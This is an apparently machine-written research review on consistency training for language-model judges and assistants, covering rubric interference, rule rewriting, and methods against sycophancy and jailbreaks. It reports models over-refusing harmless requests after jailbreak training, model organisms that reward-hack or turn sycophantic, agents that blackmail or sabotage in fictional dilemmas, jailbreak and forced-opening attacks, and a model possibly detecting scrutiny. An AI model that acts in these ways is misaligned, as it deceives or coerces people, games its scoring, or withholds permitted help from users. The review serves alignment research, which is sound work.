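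The clearest evidence that models apply rules inconsistently is that their verdicts change when the rules are reordered or irrelevant ones are added, which no canon of interpretation could justify. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. It compared verdicts before and after shuffling the criteria or adding criteria written for unrelated questions. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, shuffling left every score unchanged for only 26% of the answers that Qwen3-14B marked. With irrelevant criteria added, the figure for Qwen3-32B was 20%. This is a strict measure, since a question has seven or eight criteria on average and one changed score counts as a failure. But random variation was small, as the models agreed with themselves at least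 98% of the time when they marked the same thing again.

Reordering a statute's sections doesn't change its meaning, though reading it alongside another statute may well do so. So at least part of the effect is error.

It doesn't follow that verdicts on one criterion at a time are the better ones. Yu and colleagues compared both kinds with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

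| Judge, before training | Agreement with GPT-4.1, one criterion at a time | Agreement with GPT-4.1, all criteria together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw all the criteria together. Seeing the other criteria may have helped these models understand each one, although the differences are small and GPT-4.1 is only another judge. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish helpful context from harmful interference with their method.

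### Training Gemma to agree with itself

Liao and colleagues trained the judge's verdict on the whole ruleset to match its single-rule verdicts. They consider the opposite direction equally valid and say designers should choose deliberately. They used reinforcement learning with GRPO because supervised training on consistent answers had worked poorly in early trials. The judge was so often inconsistent that consistent answers were expensive to collect, and the trained models did badly on new scenarios.

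The target, or anchor, comes from a frozen copy of the model. Before training starts, this copy judges each scenario against each rule twice, in separate calls. During training, the model judges the scenario against the whole ruleset, and its reward is the estimated probability that its verdict equals the highest of the frozen copy's single-rule verdicts. If $P_i$ stands for the share of the copy's two verdicts on rule $i$, the rewards are

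$$r(\text{yes}) = 1 - \prod_i P_i(\text{not yes}) \qquad r(\text{no}) = \prod_i P_i(\text{no})$$

and "unsure" earns whatever remains of 1. Imagine that the copy wavers on five rules, answering "yes" once and "no" once for each, and answers "no" both times for the other 52. The reward for "yes" is then 1 − (½)⁵, or about 0.97, and the reward for "no" is about 0.03. Five separate doubts become a near-certain violation. This follows from treating the calls as independent and any single violation as decisive, but a human reader might reasonably see a borderline reply.

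Smaller rewards encourage the model to list a verdict for every rule and to make its overall verdict fit that list.

Training on the ruleset could also change how the model judges rules one at a time, since the same parameters produce both kinds of verdict. The two might then meet somewhere in the middle, which isn't what the researchers wanted. To hold the single-rule verdicts in place, they replay the frozen copy's single-rule answers and penalise the trained model for predicting their words differently. If the copy gives word $w$ a probability of $p_0(w)$ and the trained model gives it $p_\theta(w)$, the penalty at each position is

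$$\sum_w p_0(w)\, \log \frac{p_0(w)}{p_\theta(w)}$$

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The penalty does the job that labelled sentence pairs did in 2018, when they kept a classifier's answers from drifting while the inconsistency loss worked on the rest.

After training on about 4,100 scenarios, Gemma-4-31B's inconsistency rate on the 500 held-out scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The researchers had meant to change the model's verdicts on the whole ruleset, and 36.4% of these changed, compared with only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts. The model also reasoned at greater length about the ruleset, averaging 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words), up from 1,600, and examined each rule in more depth.

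The same recipe also made Qwen3-8B far more consistent, but the model found a much simpler solution, which was to answer "yes" to almost everything when it saw the whole ruleset. This is the opposite of vacuous satisfaction, because the model satisfies "if a rule is violated, the ruleset is violated" by asserting the conclusion rather than denying the premise. Answering "yes" is wrong only when no rule is violated, which can't have happened often with 57 rules, several of them about style.

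Gemma still used all three answers after training, so it hadn't collapsed in this way, but it may have moved partway towards it. Nearly all the original inconsistencies were lenient, so most of the changed verdicts presumably went from "no" to "yes". A general leaning towards "yes" would produce some of that improvement even if the model read the rules no more closely. The longer reasoning counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

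### New scenarios, old rules

Liao and colleagues trained and tested on the same 57 rules, changing only the scenarios. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the judge learned to check each rule it is given or just learned which replies tend to break rules in this particular list. If it only learned the list, it would still do well on the held-out scenarios but could be useless with another company's rules. BERT similarly solved new logic problems from the generator used in its training but failed on those from a different one.

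A simple test would show whether the trained judge applies the rules it is given or has learned to recognise bad replies. For each reply that the judge marks as violating the ruleset, the test would delete every rule that the judge marks as violated when given the rules one at a time, then ask again whether the reply violates the ruleset. The answer should now be "no", unless the judge is responding to the quality of the reply rather than to the rules.

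Yu and colleagues offer better evidence on new rules, because each ResearchQA question comes with its own criteria. A model can't memorise the list when the list keeps changing. Their training method, called SARA, resembles the one that taught Qwen to recover partway through a harmful answer:

1. The model marks an answer against all the criteria at once, writing a short analysis of each.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model reads each analysis, but sees only the criterion that it concerns. At every word, it calculates which words it would consider likely next.
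3. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards those of the copy.

The model thus learns to write about each criterion as if the others weren't there. Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones. On ResearchQA, agreement between Qwen3-14B's joint and separate verdicts rose from 76.8% to 90.0%.

They then tested the ResearchQA-trained model on two other datasets without further training. The table shows how often its joint and separate verdicts agreed.

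| Test set | Untrained | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK (general instructions) | 72.2% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 87.4% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

The transfer to FLASK is impressive, since training on ResearchQA worked slightly better than training on FLASK itself. But FLASK is more like ResearchQA than HealthBench is, because FLASK and ResearchQA both ask for a score on a five-point scale, while HealthBench asks whether a criterion is met. On HealthBench the gain was 1.6 points, and the share of conversations in which every verdict matched stayed at 34%, about 17 of the 50 in the test set. Yu and colleagues conclude that SARA teaches a general ability. The evidence supports them when the subject changes but the kind of marking is familiar, but there is only slight evidence that the ability extends to a new kind of marking.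 No one has tried the method on anything as long or as full of conflicts as a company's specification.

Greater consistency didn't always bring better verdicts, either. After training on HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's more often (75.5%, up from 72.6%), but Qwen3-8B's agreed less often (73.1%, down from 77.3%). Before training, Qwen3-8B was one of the two models whose joint verdicts were closer to GPT-4.1's than their separate verdicts were, so training it to imitate its separate verdicts may have taught it to repeat their mistakes.

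A judge would also have to handle rules in unfamiliar wording. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that Lim and colleagues found that safety judges change their verdicts when someone rephrases the rubric. They propose training judges on progressively more varied wordings. Varied training data also worked for BERT, which learned to compare numbers in sentence pairs only after seeing a wide range of them.

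### Rewriting the rules instead

Some inconsistency comes from the rules themselves. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude and gave them, one at a time, to five open models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of scenarios. Consistency with single-rule verdicts is an unreliable standard when models disagree about a rule even when they see it alone.

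Courts reduce such disagreement by telling judges how to interpret laws and by rewriting vague ones. He et al. tried both approaches. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal canons, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. Telling all five models to use the same strategy usually made them agree more, though for some rules only a few strategies helped.

For the rewriting, they gave one model each of the 12 strategies in turn and measured how far the 12 verdicts on a scenario disagreed. Their measure is entropy:

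$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\, \log P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of readings that lead to verdict $y$. With logarithms to base 2, $D$ is 0 if all 12 agree, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts. A second model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered the entropy. These are two of the results on 5,000 held-out conversations:

| Original rule: the response must... | Entropy | Revised rule: the response must... | Entropy |
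|---|---|---|---|
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty... | 0.265 | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty... | 0.027 |

The second revision makes agreement easier by changing what the rule requires. The original rule required a response to speak against torture, so readers could disagree about whether a soup recipe, which neither opposes torture nor promotes it, complies. The revision only requires a response not to speak for torture, so the recipe plainly complies. (One passage of the paper describes the change the other way round.) Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues warn that their procedure doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended.

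RuleForge, which Liao and colleagues built on this work, revises a whole ruleset. One agent invents scenarios that the 12 readings judge differently, and another amends the rules to remove the disagreement. In the experiments, Gemma-4-31B played both agents and the judge. The objective is

$$\min_{C}\; \Big[\, \max_{s}\, \text{Amb}_C(s) + \lambda\, \Omega(C) \,\Big]$$

where $C$ is the ruleset, $s$ a scenario, $\text{Amb}_C(s)$ the entropy of the verdicts and $\Omega(C)$ a penalty for departing from the original meaning. It has the same shape as adversarial regularisation:

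| | Adversarial regularisation | RuleForge |
|---|---|---|
| The search looks for... | sentences on which the model breaks a rule | scenarios on which readings of the rules disagree |
| The other side then changes... | the model's parameters | the text of the rules |
| A trivial solution would be... | giving every pair the same answer | a ruleset that permits everything |
| What guards against it | the loss on labelled data | the penalty for changing the meaning |

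RuleForge shares the older method's main limitation, which is that it can repair only the ambiguities its search finds. It also departs from its formula in practice. The amending agent lowers the *average* disagreement over the scenarios collected so far, and the search adds harder scenarios only once the ruleset does well on the existing ones.

The researchers ran RuleForge ten times, kept the two rulesets with the highest training reward, and measured the same judge's inconsistency on 500 held-out scenarios. One ruleset made 17.8% of scenarios consistent and the other 21.4%, while 4.0% became inconsistent. Since Gemma had been inconsistent in about 70% of scenarios, more than half would still be inconsistent. However, RuleForge trained only on disagreement between readings, so reducing that disagreement also helped reduce inconsistency.

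Some of the improvement may come from weaker rules rather than clearer ones. In one ruleset, "Be warm" became a rule to sound friendly and empathetic except where the user's prompt or a requested persona calls for another tone. Several other rules gained the same exception. A rule with an exception is harder to break, so the judge will report fewer single-rule violations, which leaves fewer chances for the two kinds of verdict to differ. Agreement between models is a poor guide to whether the rules have improved. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made language-model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

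Both rulesets also gained rules about which rules come first, and these contradict each other. One puts the rules on safety and law first, while the other puts them second, after the user's explicit instructions. An automatic scorer meant to penalise changes of meaning gave both a penalty of zero. Liao and colleagues defend both as valid readings of their simplified list, which had no ranking. They add that people should check whatever RuleForge produces and that the ranking is for the designers to choose. OpenAI had already chosen a ranking in the original specification, which places its rule against encouraging self-harm at the root level, where no user can override it.

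## What happens when consistency training is applied to an assistant's behaviour?

Developers also want assistants to be consistent in ways that logic doesn't require. For instance, the answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. Yet many models answer correctly when someone simply asks, but agree with a wrong answer if the user mentions believing it, which researchers call sycophancy. Each reply can look reasonable by itself, so the inconsistency is visible only when someone compares the two, as with a pair of swapped captions.

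### From logical rules to behavioural ones

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on such comparisons directly. They describe a rule by a relation $R$ between two prompts and a relation $S$ between the two answers:

$$\phi = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } R(x_1, x_2) \text{ holds and } S(y_1, y_2) \text{ does not} \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

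For sycophancy, $R$ holds if the prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ ask the same thing and differ only in the user's stated opinion. $S$ holds if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ mean the same. One way to train is to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training objective and $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ is the average of $\phi$ over sampled pairs. This has the form of adversarial regularisation without the search for the worst case.

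A model can escape rule 2, the symmetry of contradiction, by no longer answering "contradiction", because the body of that rule is about the model's own answer. The body of a behavioural rule is about the prompts, which the model can't change. But the model can still satisfy the sycophancy rule trivially by giving every prompt the same reply.

The sycophancy rule also requires the answer to stay the same, while many logical rules require it to change. For example, adding "not" to a question should reverse the answer. The general formula covers both cases, but training a model to ignore differences between prompts won't necessarily teach it which differences matter. Llama 2 became worse at negation after training on implication because it ignored the "not".

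Pres and colleagues point out that ordinary training scores one answer at a time, and that sycophancy has persisted despite ever more training data. They add that recognising a conflict between two answers is often easier than writing a good answer, so a language model can do much of the checking. They also hope that training on many relations would teach models to be consistent in general, much as instruction training taught them to follow instructions in unfamiliar formats, but no experiment has yet shown this.

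They answer several objections:

- **The method only moves the difficulty** from writing good answers to specifying $R$ and $S$. They reply that relations are usually easier to specify. That may be true of exam questions, but it can be hard to decide which details are irrelevant. A user who mentions having diabetes should get different advice about diet.
- **A model could avoid contradictions by being overly cautious.** They accept this and recommend keeping the ordinary objective, or limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour.
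- **Consistency could make a model too rigid** for tasks that depend on context. They regard this as an open question.
- **Pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself and its situation.** A model with bad aims could use this picture to recognise when it is under scrutiny. They reply that a model that reliably describes its own behaviour should be easier to oversee, but they still want tests for deception.

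### Training a model on its own unbiased answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed a simple version of this idea, known as BCT:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and keep its answer, including its reasoning.
2. Add a sentence in which the user suggests one of the options, picked at random.
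3. Train the model to give the answer from step 1 to the prompt from step 2.

Nobody has to know the correct answer. The suggestion is sometimes correct, so the model can't do well by rejecting whatever the user suggests.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions, then tested it on other sets of questions. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it, but for those marked with an asterisk, they measured how often the model changed its answer. They trained the control model on its own answers to the plain questions.

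| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?"* | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Examples in which good bets always win | 34% | 33% | 25% |
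| Model has already given a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two texts to compare appear in the opposite order* | 51% | 48% | 49% |

On the eight untrained cues, the bias fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control, so the model had learned to do more than ignore one kind of sentence. Varying the wording of the user's suggestion during training helped, as variety had with sentence pairs. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording, the average reduction was only 20%.

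BCT barely reduced the effect of wrong arguments, perhaps because the model copied their faulty steps instead of just favouring an answer. It did not reduce the effect of the order of two texts, where the prompt has no added words for the model to learn to ignore. The order test is the closest to a logical rule, because it checks for a symmetry like that of rule 2.

BCT can also fail on the cue it targets. In an example from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a user promoted a wrong answer to a question about inflation. A Qwen3-8B model trained with BCT still argued that inflation encourages households to save more.

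### Matching answers or internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts:

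$$\big\lVert h_{\text{with cue}} - h_{\text{plain}} \big\rVert^2$$

The penalty is an average over all layers and over the words that both prompts share at the end. The plain activations come from the original model and stay fixed.

The researchers also applied both methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play. They trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, they trained only on requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, so the answer it learned to repeat was always a refusal. In the table, the last two columns each average two test sets, and the harmless requests are ones that look harmful.

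| Model and training | Resisted a wrong suggestion | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| with BCT | 89.2% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| with ACT | 86.7% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| with BCT | 79.5% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| with ACT | 80.1% | 47.5% | 97.1% |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. A model that refuses everything fits the jailbreak training data perfectly, so this problem resembles BERT's drift towards "neutral". Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would largely prevent these refusals, and some milder settings caused fewer of them. The harmless tests had only 191 prompts in total, so small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

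The sycophancy test used new questions but the same cue as in training. The jailbreak tests mixed familiar and new disguises, with no separate figures for each, so it's unclear how much of the protection extended to new disguises.

BCT also works best with the model's own current answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier experiment, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, its accuracy was 89.1%.

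Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more internal targets: the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, and the activations in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each word separately. Both methods made the model better at resisting suggested answers than BCT did.

However, methods that match internal states over the prompt can't stop an attack that comes after the prompt. If an attacker forces the reply to begin "Yes, absolutely", the prompt is the same with and without the attack, so the internal states over it already match. BCT trains the reply itself, and it completely removed the extra compliance with harmful requests that these forced openings caused.

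The researchers also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one problem helped with others. "Frustration" here means distressed-sounding replies after a user keeps rejecting the model's answers.

| Trained against | Bias towards suggested answers (untrained = 1) | Jailbreaks that worked | Frustration (0 to 10) | Extra compliance after a forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52% |
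| Suggested answers (feed-forward) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34% |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34% |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40% |

Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

The jailbreak row is harder to explain. Consistency training on jailbreaks more than halved the bias towards suggested answers and nearly eliminated frustration, but it didn't reduce jailbreaks on this test. The wider gains therefore probably came from some effect of the training other than a learned resistance to jailbreaks.

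Transfer was clearer with personas. A list of harmless biographical facts about Hitler can lead a model to answer as if it were Hitler. After BCT on that persona alone, Gemma no longer adopted any of the 44 personas tested, 43 of which were not used in training. But no method stopped the attack when the facts came after the question instead of before it. In 2017, adversarial training had similarly failed to protect reading comprehension models against a misleading sentence in a new position.

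### Can consistency training make bad behaviour worse?

BCT assumes that the model's answer to the plain prompt is the one worth keeping. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already behaves badly. They made 108 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave, from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four problems:

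- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as writing code that passes only the specific tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** harmful behaviour in general after training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlations:** relying on accidental clues, such as whether a restaurant review mentions "ambiance".
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

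They then applied BCT, ACT and five methods that retrain a model on answers it has generated. The first of these five picks the answer the model gives the highest probability, and the second picks from answers generated in different ways. The third keeps answers that agree across formats, the fourth has the model revise a draft, and the fifth has it grade its own answers. The table shows how often the problem became less common across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points for BCT and ACT.

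| Problem | Runs in which it became less common | Change with BCT | Change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer selects for misbehaviour when higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and against it when they are less likely to be bad. But in most of their models, the score was almost unrelated to misbehaviour. In a test on reward hacking, generating one answer with no selection worked about as well as choosing from several.

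They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the distribution of the training answers. As a whole, the generated answers differ from what the model would usually produce, and retraining moves the model towards them. Replacing some of these answers with ones from a stronger 70B model made training less effective against reward hacking.

A control experiment suggests that this explains the reductions better than it explains the rise in sycophancy. Retraining models on their single most likely answer to each prompt reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy by 0.7. Having the model revise its drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani infer that selecting or refining answers drives the increase in sycophancy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ACT does neither and produced the largest increase.

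They also suggest that consistency training weakens erratic behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. As a rough measure of this, they compared labels from an 8B and a 70B model. The two sets of labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to their own models being so sycophantic that even answers to plain prompts were affected. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their example of a plain prompt, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. Perhaps the models had come to include praise in such answers too.

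The increase in sycophancy may matter less for models already trained as assistants. On Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but left it almost unchanged in the assistant versions. However, results on a separate safety test got worse in 489 of 494 runs. The average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

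Logical consistency training has the same basic risk, but the sentence classifiers had labelled pairs to counteract it. BCT has no such labels, so it depends on the model's starting behaviour or on a filter like the one Irpan and colleagues used for jailbreaks.

### Do the gains hold up in fresh audits?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this to 15%. When the training answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

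Training worked better on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations matched the best result from the similar scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. The results depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

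The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Each example here has its own target and the training never compares two answers, so this is not consistency training. It is relevant to logical rules only by analogy. The results suggest that a model may learn more from varied examples with good reasons than from many cases resembling the test. The experiments don't fully separate the two, since the advice conversations differed from the test scenarios in several ways.

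What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, before alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods. The agents worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, they tried to improve three to five test scores at once. If a method closes a fraction $c_i$ of the gap between the original score and a perfect score on test $i$, its overall score is the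 geometric mean:

$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 60%. The agents therefore had to find methods that helped on every test.

For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran audits in which another model invented new scenarios and talked to the trained model over several turns. The selected methods reduced almost every problem in these audits too. The trained models lost some ability to follow instructions, with scores on one standard test falling by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the problems.

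Using several tests at once seems to have been essential. When agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second test and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different test. All three improved on their own test, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

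Many of the methods resembled BCT. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One method for deception guarded against shortcuts by pairing prompts containing a false statement, which the model learned to correct, with otherwise identical prompts containing a true one, which it learned to affirm. A model can't handle both by ignoring the statement or always disagreeing with it. It has to respond to whether the statement is true, much as a model that follows logical rules has to respond to the word "not".

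Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen tests that involved the same mechanism as the training tests. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and don't expect a remedy for one to fix the other. The equivalent for logical rules is to train a model on the symmetry of contradiction and test it on new kinds of sentence. These audits didn't address the separate question of whether that model would also get better at transitivity.
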